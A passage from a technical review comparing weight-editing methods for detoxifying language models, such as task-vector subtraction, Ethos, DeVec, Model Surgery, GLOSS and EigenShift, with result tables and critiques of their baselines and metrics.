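| Non-toxic vector only | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.68 |
| Both (Ethos) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.59 |

Plain subtraction raised perplexity by 4.13 points. Adding the non-toxic vector removed 3.97 of those points, with no decomposition or threshold. The filter removed only 0.05 points on its own and 0.09 points when the non-toxic vector was already included. So almost all of Ethos's advantage in perplexity comes from the non-toxic vector.

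Gao and colleagues interpret the ablation differently, arguing that the non-toxic vector matters because it aligns the directions in U and V with the comments, which lets the filter separate general from toxic knowledge. But the edit without a filter doesn't use U or V, and its perplexity is nearly as good. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, also attributes Ethos's smaller side effects to its projection, but the ablation doesn't support this explanation.

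A simpler explanation is that the non-toxic vector cancels most of the shared component. Suppose the toxic vector is c + d and the non-toxic vector is c + n, where n is whatever is peculiar to clean comments. Then

τ_clean − λτ = n + (1 − λ)c − λd

With λ = 0.6, this edit adds 0.4c to the original model, while plain subtraction takes away 0.6c. With λ = 1, the shared component cancels, leaving n − d, a contrastive vector between clean and toxic comments. This explanation requires no assumption about which entries of a matrix contain toxicity. The developer only needs two sets of comments that differ in toxicity and little else.

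The results for the two smaller models, again with λ = 0.6, fit this explanation too:

| Model and edit | Toxicity rate | Average toxicity score | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, unedited | 24.5% | 0.287 | 23.70 |
| Plain subtraction | 7.5% | 0.107 | 25.73 |
| Non-toxic vector only | 2.5% | 0.032 | 23.63 |
| Ethos | 0.5% | 0.015 | 23.59 |
| OPT-350M, unedited | 18.5% | 0.225 | 18.56 |
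| Plain subtraction | 4.0% | 0.053 | 20.26 |
| Non-toxic vector only | 5.5% | 0.081 | 18.31 |
| Ethos | 3.0% | 0.042 | 18.30 |

With the non-toxic vector, both small models predicted Wikipedia slightly better than before the edit. The filter again made almost no difference to perplexity, but it may help a little with toxicity. Across the three models, adding the filter reduced the number of toxic texts from 18 to 7 out of 600, and it lowered the average toxicity score in each model. Sampling error would rarely produce such a difference. But Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and it isn't clear why removing the smallest parts of the toxic vector should make subtracting it more effective.

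Comparing the methods at a single λ is somewhat unfair to plain subtraction. At λ = 0.6, it was past the point where its perplexity rises steeply, so a smaller λ would have narrowed the perplexity gap while leaving more toxicity. Another control would be to add the non-toxic vector without subtracting anything. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments had already lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 4.8% to 1.8%, so part of Ethos's effect on toxicity may not come from subtraction.

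Gao and colleagues also used Ethos to make models forget passages memorised in training. This task had no equivalent of the non-toxic comments, so they used only the filter, which again performed about the same as plain subtraction. With λ = 1, plain subtraction reduced the share of passages that GPT-Neo-1.3B could complete word for word from 44.7% to 3.8%, at a perplexity of 11.80. Ethos reduced it to 4.4%, at a perplexity of 11.77.

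### Ethos on an instruction-following model

For their largest test, Gao and colleagues turned Llama2-7B into an instruction-following model, Alpaca-7B, by training an adapter on 52,000 instructions with answers. This adapter replaced the non-toxic vector. They trained the toxic adapter on the toxic instruction pairs from Zhang and colleagues and tested on the same 200 instructions as the Ext-Sub experiments.

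| Alpaca-7B | Reference perplexity | Toxicity rate | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.265 | 10.5% | 0.156 |
| After toxic training | 5.260 | 56.5% | 0.634 |
| No filter, λ = 0.5 | 5.259 | 6.0% | 0.097 |
| No filter, λ = 1 | 5.273 | 6.0% | 0.107 |
| Ethos, λ = 0.5 | 5.258 | 5.0% | 0.087 |
| Ethos, λ = 1 | 5.269 | 5.5% | 0.094 |

Ethos roughly halved the number of toxic answers, from 21 to 10, with almost no change in perplexity. The filter accounts for one or two answers of that reduction. Doubling λ brought no further improvement, and it's unclear why.

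In one published example, the unedited model complied with a request to describe a politician in derogatory terms, and Detoxify scored its answer 0.98. The edited model replied that it was an AI language model and couldn't express itself that way. Gao and colleagues also tested factual knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and programming, and found that the edited models did about as well as the original Llama2-7B and Alpaca.

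They give no result for plain subtraction, saying it doesn't apply to this experiment. But adding an instruction adapter and subtracting λ times a toxic adapter is what Hu and colleagues call direct subtraction, so the rows without a filter are a plain-subtraction baseline with a different label.

The two studies applied the same formula to similar models, with toxic training data from the same source, but reached different conclusions about the damage. Hu and colleagues saw text starting to repeat when λ rose above about 0.6, while Gao and colleagues found almost unchanged perplexity at λ = 1. They used different versions of LLaMA and different training settings, which may fully explain the difference. They also measured damage differently, and a model with a good reference perplexity can still get stuck repeating itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity was their main measure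 of language ability and recommend using more kinds of test.

### DeVec

DeVec compares the toxic vector with other task vectors. To get these, Damirchi and colleagues downloaded fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B from Hugging Face and subtracted the original weights from each. They report seven of these models in the main text but list ten in the appendix, including models trained on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and text in 500 languages, as well as several chat models.

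The method compares the directions in which two weight changes can alter a layer's output. Let W₁ be the toxic change to a matrix and W₂ another model's change to the same matrix. The steps are:

1. Decompose each change with singular value decomposition, Wᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ. The columns of Uᵢ are the output directions that the change affects.
2. Build the projection Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ, which keeps the part of any vector that lies in those directions and discards the rest.
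3. Multiply the projections, P = P₁P₂, and find the eigenvectors of P. These are the vectors that P only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called the eigenvalue.
4. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 as the columns of a matrix Z. These are the shared directions.
5. Compute the shared component, W_shared = ZZᵀW₁, and subtract it from W₁ to get the unique component.

To compare more than two vectors, the method chains their projections, P₁P₂…P_k. In the toxicity experiment, Damirchi and colleagues applied the method iteratively to remove what the toxic vector shares with the other vectors. They then subtracted only the component unique to the toxic vector from LLaMA-2-7B.

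The eigenvalues work as a measure of overlap because a direction that belongs to both changes passes through both projections intact, with an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that belongs to only one of them, and is perpendicular to the other, disappears. For two lines at an angle φ, the eigenvalue is cos²φ:

| Angle between the lines | Eigenvalue | Shared at a threshold of 0.85? |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | Yes |
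| 20° | 0.88 | Yes |
| 30° | 0.75 | No |
| 90° | 0 | No |

At the threshold of 0.85, two lines therefore count as shared if they are within about 23° of each other. Unlike Ext-Sub, DeVec finds no shared component when two changes are perpendicular.

The projections are informative only if each change affects a limited number of directions. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix at least slightly in every direction, so Pᵢ would leave every vector unchanged and everything would count as shared. For fully fine-tuned models, DeVec therefore also needs a rule for ignoring very small changes.

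Damirchi and colleagues found some evidence from image models that the shared component is useful. Adding the shared component of vectors for three large image collections raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by more than half a percentage point, while adding the unique components had almost no effect. In another experiment, the shared component of two vectors for reading digits helped with traffic signs more than either full vector did. The equivalent test for toxicity would subtract only the shared part of a toxic vector and check whether the model stays as toxic as before.

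### DeVec's results on LLaMA-2-7B

Damirchi and colleagues trained one toxic vector on toxic text from ToxiGen and another on toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts. They used rank-256 DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of a weight change separately. The table compares DeVec with plain subtraction, supervised fine-tuning and four other detoxification methods, including Model Surgery, which uses a toxicity probe to choose which rows of the weight matrices to edit. Lower toxicity and a higher control average are better.

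| Method | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited LLaMA-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| Safe activation | 71.9 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| Feature subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
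| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

DeVec has two control averages because each toxic vector produces a different edited model. The individual control tasks show where plain subtraction lost its points and how many of them DeVec saved:

| Control task | Unedited | Plain subtraction | DeVec, two edited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 and 14.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 37.8 and 36.3 |
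| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 41.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 and 39.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 and 48.1 |

DeVec reduced toxicity much more than plain subtraction did and lost fewer points on the control tasks. In the paper's main result, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 79.1 to 32.1. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or about 59%, though the paper describes it as a 47% reduction. On RealToxicityPrompts, the relative reduction was about 89%.

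These are the best results of the three methods, but they are hard to interpret, partly because the toxic vectors came from the same two datasets as the tests. Damirchi and colleagues tested on separate parts of the data, but those parts still share the style and subjects of the training text. If they tested each vector on the dataset it came from, as the layout of the results suggests, no single edited model achieved both 32.1 and 5.9. Testing the ToxiGen vector on RealToxicityPrompts, and vice versa, would show how much of the effect carries over to other toxic text.

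The other problem is that the plain-subtraction baseline may have used a different toxic vector. Damirchi and colleagues write that they took their baselines from the paper on Model Surgery, although they mark only contrastive decoding, safe activation and feature subtraction as coming from there. If the plain-subtraction result also came from that paper, its toxic vector was probably different, and its weak effect on ToxiGen might be due to different training data. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the shared component. A fair comparison would subtract the same toxic vector with and without its shared component, over a range of λ.

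The better evidence for DeVec is that control accuracy fell more slowly as λ increased when the collection of other models was larger, as expected if each added vector helps to identify more of the shared component. It fell fastest when the collection contained only two chat models. Even with the full collection, control accuracy still fell at high values of λ, so what remained of the toxic vector wasn't purely toxic.

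Damirchi and colleagues set the threshold for counting a direction as shared at 0.85, for both images and text, because it gave a good balance in their experiments. When they raised it, fewer directions counted as shared, and control accuracy fell sharply in stronger edits. At 0.8, more directions counted as shared, and the model stayed more toxic.

Which directions count as shared also depends on the models in the collection. One of them is an "uncensored" version of LLaMA-2-Chat. If its training made abuse more likely, some toxic directions would count as shared, and DeVec would leave them in the model. The projections don't depend on the sign of a weight change, so Meta's own LLaMA-2-Chat could cause a similar error if learning to refuse abusive requests changes the weights along the same directions as learning to write abuse.

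### Other ways to limit the overlap

Another method, UNLEARN, requires the developer to specify which abilities to keep. *Unlearning in LLMs* describes how it finds the directions in the weights that belong to a task by training one layer at a time with the others frozen. UNLEARN then estimates where the directions for the task to forget overlap with those for the task to keep. It does this using singular value decomposition and the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes vectors perpendicular by removing the parts they share. This step is meant for similar tasks, where simply subtracting one can harm the other.

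That harm can be severe for robot skills. Among the five skills that Wang and colleagues could suppress, removing one lowered the robot's success at another by at least 50 percentage points in 14 cases.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent the overlap during fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular. The penalty brought vectors for different image tasks, which were otherwise noticeably correlated, closer to perpendicular. In a larger CLIP model, subtracting vectors trained with the penalty lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks by 10 percentage points more than subtracting vectors trained without it. A developer has to apply the penalty while training the vector, so it can't repair a toxic adapter that already exists.

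Subtracting the vector only from the layers where the unwanted behaviour is concentrated would be simpler, but this didn't work when Wang and colleagues tried it. They subtracted the vector from one band of layers at a time in their robot model's 24-layer language network. The robot still succeeded at the unwanted skill 80–100% of the time, whichever band they chose, but never succeeded after they subtracted the vector from all the layers. The single-band edits were also smaller, because each band contains only part of the vector, so a stronger subtraction from one band might have worked.

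## Contrastive vectors and direct edits to toxic directions

Ext-Sub, DeVec and the filter in Ethos all search a toxic vector for its shared component. A developer can avoid this search by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the opposite behaviour, in the same style, and taking the difference between the two copies, which cancels whatever both learned. Other methods use no toxic model and look for toxic directions in the original model's weights and activations.

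### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call the first approach contrastive weight steering. They ask a model simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that requests a trait, and under another that requests its opposite. They then drop the system prompts and train one small LoRA adapter on each set of answers. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two resulting models, the contrastive vector is

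w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (θ₊ − θ_pre) − (θ₋ − θ_pre) = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding λw to the original model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

The shared component cancels, as it does with the non-toxic vector in Ethos, leaving w = d₊ − d₋, where d₊ and d₋ are the components specific to each behaviour. Both sets of answers come from the same model and the same kind of question, so most of what is unrelated to the trait should cancel. But subtracting λw also adds λd₋, so the edited model gains whatever is specific to the opposite behaviour.

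Fierro and Roger tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), "evilness" and the refusal of harmful requests, but not toxicity. They mainly compared their method with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations every time it runs, without changing its weights.

Weight steering worked better than activation steering on sycophancy questions unlike the training data, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. The evilness test used multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. Activation steering generalized less well to direct answers, and when the model reasoned first, its reasoning and final answer disagreed more often. The refusal test used a model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems, and gave it harmful questions worded like those problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering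 built from the same refusal data did not.

They concede that they tried only one kind of activation steering and looked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. The second limitation matters. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared contrastive vectors with plain task vectors and also tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written answers. The table shows the results of subtracting each kind of vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait. The unedited model solved 77.1% of the mathematics problems.

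| Trait | Trait score, unedited | Plain vector | Contrastive vector | GSM8K, plain vector | GSM8K, contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7% | 77.6% |

The unedited scores are presumably so high because the prompts asked for the trait. In a companion experiment, the same model scored 0 for evil.

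Contrastive vectors suppressed every trait more than plain vectors did, and in two cases they also did less harm. In the third, the model lost almost all its ability to solve mathematics problems, although its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%. The added λd₋ may explain this. If the opposite of making things up is saying "I don't know", a strong push in that direction would ruin written answers but mostly spare multiple-choice ones. A detoxified model could fail similarly if the "non-toxic" answers were mostly refusals.

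Perin and colleagues' own method needs no fine-tuning. They take the average difference in activations between answers with and without the trait, as in activation steering, and convert it into a rank-one change to a weight matrix. The change moves the layer's output only along the steering vector, and they choose its input side so that a typical input moves the output in the right direction. Subtracting the change lowered the three trait scores to 0.5, 1.9 and 14.6, each lower than with the contrastive vectors, and the model still solved at least 76.7% of the mathematics problems. They did not test toxicity either, but the result suggests that a developer may not need a toxic model to find a useful direction.

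### Model Surgery

A model's activations reveal fairly reliably whether the text it is processing is toxic. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, use this to edit the weights in three steps:

1. Average the final layer's activations over each text, and train a linear probe on toxic and non-toxic comments. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights give a toxic direction p. On LLaMA-2-7B, it classified about 90% of unseen comments correctly.
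2. Compare p with the rows of each layer's gate matrix, which controls how strongly the units of the feed-forward network respond. Select the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that point most nearly away from p. Their units tend to stay off when the text is toxic.
3. Add αp to each selected row, with α = 1.08.

Gate rows only read the activations, so adding a toxic direction p to a row makes its unit more active on toxic inputs. Suppose that a row v gives v·x = −2 on a toxic input x, so its unit is off, and that p·x = 3. After adding 1.08p, the row gives −2 + 1.08 × 3 = 1.24, and the unit turns on. For a mathematics problem, p·x is close to zero, so the row's output barely changes. The edit therefore acts mainly on toxic text, where it switches on units whose output leads away from toxic continuations. Subtracting p from the rows most aligned with it was less effective. It lowered LLaMA-2-7B's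 toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 34.8 but did not lower it on ToxiGen.

Wang, Yue and colleagues tested four models. The control average covers mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge and questions in many languages.

| Model, before → after | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 79.1 → 39.9 | 51.4 → 5.2 | 35.9 → 34.9 | 6.10 → 6.53 |
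| CodeLLaMA-7B | 83.5 → 43.6 | 48.2 → 10.9 | 33.1 → 32.9 | 7.51 → 8.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.1 → 32.5 | 46.9 → 7.7 | 53.7 → 53.2 | 5.83 → 6.02 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 84.2 → 67.7 | 43.5 → 11.8 | 59.8 → 58.6 | 3.68 → 4.04 |

These reductions are large and the side effects small, although the edit reduced toxicity on ToxiGen much less for the largest model. Plain subtraction of a toxic vector from LLaMA-2-7B left more toxicity on both benchmarks and raised perplexity to 7.69. These plain-subtraction scores are identical to the baseline scores in DeVec's comparison, so that baseline almost certainly used a different toxic vector from DeVec.

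When Wang, Yue and colleagues added p to random rows instead of the selected ones, toxicity still fell to 15.0 on RealToxicityPrompts but only to 74.5 on ToxiGen. When they added a random direction to the selected rows, toxicity was 41.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and 76.9 on ToxiGen. The direction alone accounts for much of the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, but reducing toxicity on ToxiGen, whose texts often express prejudice without swearing, also depends on editing the right rows.

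The strength α needs careful tuning. In one example, the unedited model continued "pain-in-the" with a mild swear word. It still did so at α = 0.5, but wrote "neck" at 0.8 and "soul" at 1.0, which is inoffensive but not idiomatic.

### GLOSS

The second matrix of a feed-forward network contains a fixed vector, called a value vector, for each hidden unit, and the network adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the activations. Some researchers have looked for toxicity in individual value vectors and called the toxic ones "toxic vectors", which are different from the toxic vectors of task arithmetic.

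Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, show why deleting individual value vectors isn't enough. When they removed the 500 most toxic ones, the average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining vectors can still combine to produce the same output, because the weights in the sum can be negative and a harmless value vector with a negative weight can point towards swear words.

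The alternative is to delete a direction from everything the network outputs. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) does this one layer at a time with a method called ProFS. ProFS applies singular value decomposition to pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences to find the main directions in which the activations of each pair differ. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to words such as "disclaimer" and "nation", so a developer who removes too many directions will start to remove ordinary subjects.

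Duan and colleagues found that this extraction is unreliable in early and late layers, where the differences are mostly noise. Their method, GLOSS, combines the layers:

1. Run 500 sentence pairs through the model and find the main directions of difference in each layer's feed-forward output, as in ProFS.
2. For each direction, list the vocabulary words it makes most likely, and compute the share that appear on a list of bad words.
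3. Keep only the directions whose share is well above average, and use principal component analysis to reduce them to a few perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_r for the whole model.
4. Replace the output matrix W of each selected feed-forward network with (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_rv_rᵀ.

Multiplying by I − P sets the output's component along each v to zero. Unlike subtraction, this can't overshoot, and repeating it has no further effect. The attention layers and the unselected feed-forward networks can still write in those directions.

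The number of directions, r, was between 5 and 14, less than half a percent of the dimensions in each model. Duan and colleagues measured the average Detoxify score of the first ten tokens after 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity score, before → after | Reference perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 → 0.262 | 11.85 → 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 → 0.253 | 10.60 → 11.38 |
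| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 → 0.214 | 9.67 → 10.14 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 → 0.283 | 13.24 → 14.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 → 0.245 | 9.71 → 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 → 0.228 | 15.76 → 17.37 |

Toxicity fell by 38–54%, and perplexity rose by 5–18%. Only the edit to Qwen3-14B kept the rise in perplexity within the half-point limit used in the first GPT-2 experiments, but the similarity between that model's output and reference Wikipedia texts on the same subjects fell from 0.49 to 0.38. ProFS reduced toxicity almost as much as GLOSS on Qwen3-14B and Gemma, to scores of 0.227 and 0.231, but with higher perplexity.

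Removing the same number of random directions left toxicity almost unchanged, so GLOSS finds something specific to toxicity. Removing random directions also raised perplexity at least as much as GLOSS did in every model. The loss in ordinary prediction therefore seems to come from removing any directions, not from a special overlap between toxicity and general ability.

It is more worrying that some of the directions correspond to words about sex and gender. The second direction corresponds to words that include "male" and "female" in Llama-3.1-8B, and to "males", "females" and "sex" in GPT-J. Deleting such directions could make it harder for a model to write about these subjects. Perplexity on Wikipedia would hardly change, and a classifier that flags identity words too often might even give the edited model a better score for avoiding them.

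### EigenShift

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, edit only the model's last matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They argue that earlier layers also help the model to recognise toxicity, an ability they want to keep. Their method, EigenShift, works as follows:

1. Decompose the last matrix into W = UΣVᵀ. Each column v of V is a direction in the activations, and the matching entry of Σ, its singular value, sets how strongly that direction affects the choice of word.
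2. Generate text, use a classifier to find the toxic words, and record the activations h just before each one. Do the same for non-toxic text.
3. For each direction, compute Δ, the average of v·h before toxic words minus its average in non-toxic text.
4. Multiply the singular values of the k directions with the largest Δ by a factor below 1.

| Model | Toxicity rate, before → after | Reference perplexity, before → after |
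|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.1% → 4.7% | 6.23 → 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% → 4.7% | 6.26 → 9.89 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% → 3.2% | 8.99 → 9.33 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% → 2.3% | 6.80 → 6.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% → 8.0% | 22.14 → 21.97 |

EigenShift's results vary a lot by model. It did very well on MPT, had almost no effect on GPT-2 XL, and raised perplexity by 58% in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral. On larger models, it cut toxicity by half or more and raised perplexity by between 1% (Mixtral) and 38% (LLaMA-13B). Accuracy on three MMLU subjects changed by at most three points in any of the five smaller models.

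To rank edits, Shaik and colleagues combine toxicity and perplexity in one number, the TPH score. If T is the fraction by which toxicity fell and P is the relative change in perplexity, then

TPH = 2TQ / (T + Q), where Q = 1 / (1 + |P|)

TPH is the harmonic mean of T and Q, so an edit scores well only if both are high. For LLaMA-2-7B, T = 0.58 and Q = 1/1.58 = 0.63, which gives a TPH of 0.60. Setting the most toxic individual neurons to zero eliminated toxicity in the same model but raised perplexity above 43,000, so TPH was only 0.0003.

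TPH penalizes moderate damage only lightly, though, because perplexity has to double before Q falls to 0.5. A gentler version of EigenShift, with a factor of 0.9, left LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity unchanged and reduced the toxicity rate to 9.0%, but its TPH was only 0.32. The edit that raised perplexity by 58% scored almost twice as high, though most developers would probably not consider it almost twice as good.

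Some of the reported scores also contain errors. On MPT, Aura, a method that dampens toxic neurons, reduced the toxicity rate from 11.13% to 2.83%. That is a 75% reduction, but Shaik and colleagues report 99.75%. They concede that Aura beat EigenShift there, with a TPH of 0.94 against 0.88, but Aura's TPH should be 0.81, so EigenShift did better.

A bigger doubt is that LLaMA-2-7B's starting toxicity rate of 11.1% probably came from a different run than the tests of different settings. In those tests, damping just five of the model's 4,096 directions by a tenth apparently lowered the rate to 9.3%, and setting five to zero lowered it to 9.4%. An edit this small can hardly have removed a sixth of the toxicity. Measured from 9.4%, the main edit halved toxicity by setting 1,024 directions, a quarter of the total, to zero. Setting only 410 to zero barely changed the rate.

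### One toxic direction or several

Model Surgery uses only one direction, GLOSS at most 14, and EigenShift over a thousand in its main test. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, approached toxicity through unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to forget something. They began with an objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. It pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps them steady on ordinary text. This objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

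They then trained a separate toxicity probe pᵢ at each of several layers and minimised

(h₁·p₁)² + (h₂·p₂)² + …

where hᵢ is layer i's activation at the last token of a toxic text. The sum is smallest when the activations are perpendicular to the toxic direction in every chosen layer. With nine layers, spread over early, middle and late parts of the network, toxicity on the challenging prompts fell by 6–24% across four models of 7–8 billion weights. The score that combines toxicity with MMLU accuracy improved in all four, most clearly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.43.

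The two objectives differ in several ways, so the gap between them doesn't prove that each layer needs its own direction. Two other results support that idea more directly. When Atil and colleagues edited only one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity stayed near its original level, and editing groups of three or more layers worked better on average. The probes from different layers also pointed in rather different directions, with most cosine similarities below 0.5.

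Duan and colleagues concluded instead that the layers share a small set of toxic directions. When they added a direction from a middle layer to the average activations of the first and last layers, the words most associated with those activations became swear words. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Two random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so even a similarity of 0.3 means that two layers have a good deal in common. Layers can also share a set of several directions while each uses a different mixture of them.

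Model Surgery applied one probe from the final layer throughout LLaMA-2-7B and reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by 90%, which is the strongest evidence that a single direction can be enough. But it uses that direction to recognise toxic text, which it does with 90% accuracy. Preventing the model from writing toxic text by deleting directions seems to require more than one, because the network has other ways to produce the same words.

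None of this counts against task vectors, because subtracting one doesn't assume that toxicity is a single direction in the activations. A toxic vector is one direction in the space of all weights, but it changes each matrix differently. A rank-8 adapter, for example, can alter eight output directions in each matrix it covers.

### What each method requires

All the methods here need access to the model's weights and a source of toxic text. They differ in how much else the developer has to supply.

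| Method | Fine-tuning | Data | Activations needed | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | One toxic model | Toxic text | No | λ |
| Contrastive weight steering | Two models with opposite behaviours | Two matching sets of answers | No | λ |
| Model Surgery | None, only a probe | Labelled toxic and non-toxic text, not paired | Yes | α, number of rows, layer for the probe |
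| GLOSS | None | 500 toxic and non-toxic sentence pairs, list of bad words | Yes | Toxicity threshold, size of the subspace, layers |
| EigenShift | None | The model's own output, labelled by a classifier | Final layer only | Damping factor, number of directions |
| Unlearning with layer probes | One model, trained to forget | Toxic text, labelled text for the probes, ordinary text | Yes | Layers |

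Paired data are the hardest requirement to meet, because someone has to write or generate a polite version of each toxic sentence. With 50 pairs, GLOSS lowered Qwen3-8B's toxicity score only to 0.428 and raised perplexity to 13.2, both worse than with 500 pairs. Going from 500 to 2,000 pairs made almost no difference.

The direct edits don't use λ, but they still require tuning. Duan and colleagues chose different layers for almost every model, starting at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and layer 20 in Gemma. Plain subtraction is easier to tune because a developer who has a toxic vector needs to search over only one number.

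## Training an adapter towards non-toxic output

A developer can train a LoRA adapter towards non-toxic text and add it to the model, so the edited matrix is W + BA. The subtraction method first trains an adapter that makes the model more toxic, then subtracts a scaled copy of it, which gives W − λBA.

Subtracting a task vector moves the weights to a point that training never reached, so the developer only discovers any damage afterwards. Direct training computes its loss at the edited weights, so each step can correct errors from the previous one, but only errors that raise the loss. One common loss measures how well the model predicts non-toxic text, and another compares toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt.

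### Next-token training on non-toxic text

Domain-adaptive training is further training on a particular kind of text. Detoxification uses the same procedure as training a toxic adapter, but on clean text. Toxic text never enters the loss, so training makes an insult less probable only indirectly, by making other tokens more probable when all the probabilities must add up to 1.

This training had a modest effect on GPT-2 Large. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that it lowered expected maximum toxicity on harmless prompts from 0.527 to 0.428 and raised generation perplexity from 25.5 to 31.2. The paper's own method trains a helper only on toxic comments, then lowers the probability of the tokens the helper favours at each generation step. This method reduced expected maximum toxicity to 0.254, with a perplexity of 27.5.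 Toxic examples may therefore be more informative than clean ones, though the method has to run the helper for every token.

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested domain-adaptive training on five models with 126 million to 530 billion weights. All five had been trained on the same data and were about equally toxic. For 57–59% of prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

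The result depended on the choice of clean text. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, training on the least toxic 2% of a web collection lowered this toxicity probability from 59% to 43%. Training on the less toxic half of 100,000 texts that the model had written lowered it to 37%. Training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic raised it to 61%. Wang, Ping and colleagues suspect that these comments were still more toxic on average than the model's own filtered text. Ilharco and colleagues did make GPT-2 less toxic by training it on clean comments, but they tested it with a prompt that already reads like a comment.

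Larger models were harder to detoxify. Training on the self-written text lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. Training the largest model for five epochs instead of three lowered it by another four points, but increased the average accuracy loss on nine other tasks from 2.0 to 5.8 points.

Wang, Ping and colleagues then froze the models and trained adapters. These adapters, an older kind than LoRA, are small extra layers that compress the activations to 1,024 numbers and expand them again. The perplexities in the table were measured on held-out text from the models' original training data.

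| Model and training text | Toxicity probability, full training | Toxicity probability, adapter | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, full training | Perplexity, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, web text | 43% | 45% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 10.39 |
| 8.3 billion, web text | 45% | 45% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 7.99 |
| 8.3 billion, self-written | 38% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.91 | 8.88 |
| 530 billion, web text | 49% | 49% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 6.69 |
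| 530 billion, self-written | 43% | 41% | 6.27 | 7.86 | 7.22 |

For the two larger models, adapter training stopped when the adapted model was about as toxic as the fully trained one, so their perplexities are fairly comparable. The adapter's advantage is clear only at 530 billion weights, where training on web text raised perplexity by 0.42 points with an adapter and by 1.05 with full training. Some of that advantage may come from the stopping rule, because full training ran for a fixed three epochs and its later steps reduced toxicity less and less for each point of perplexity they added.

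Developers can also clean the text before a model first learns from it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues use a language model to find toxic passages in the raw training data and rewrite them while keeping their meaning.

### Preference training with DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts toxic text into the loss. Each training example has a prompt x, a non-toxic continuation y₊ and a toxic continuation y₋. For each example, DPO computes

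m = log[π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − log[π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

and training minimises the average loss over all examples. The terms are:

- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole continuation y after the prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
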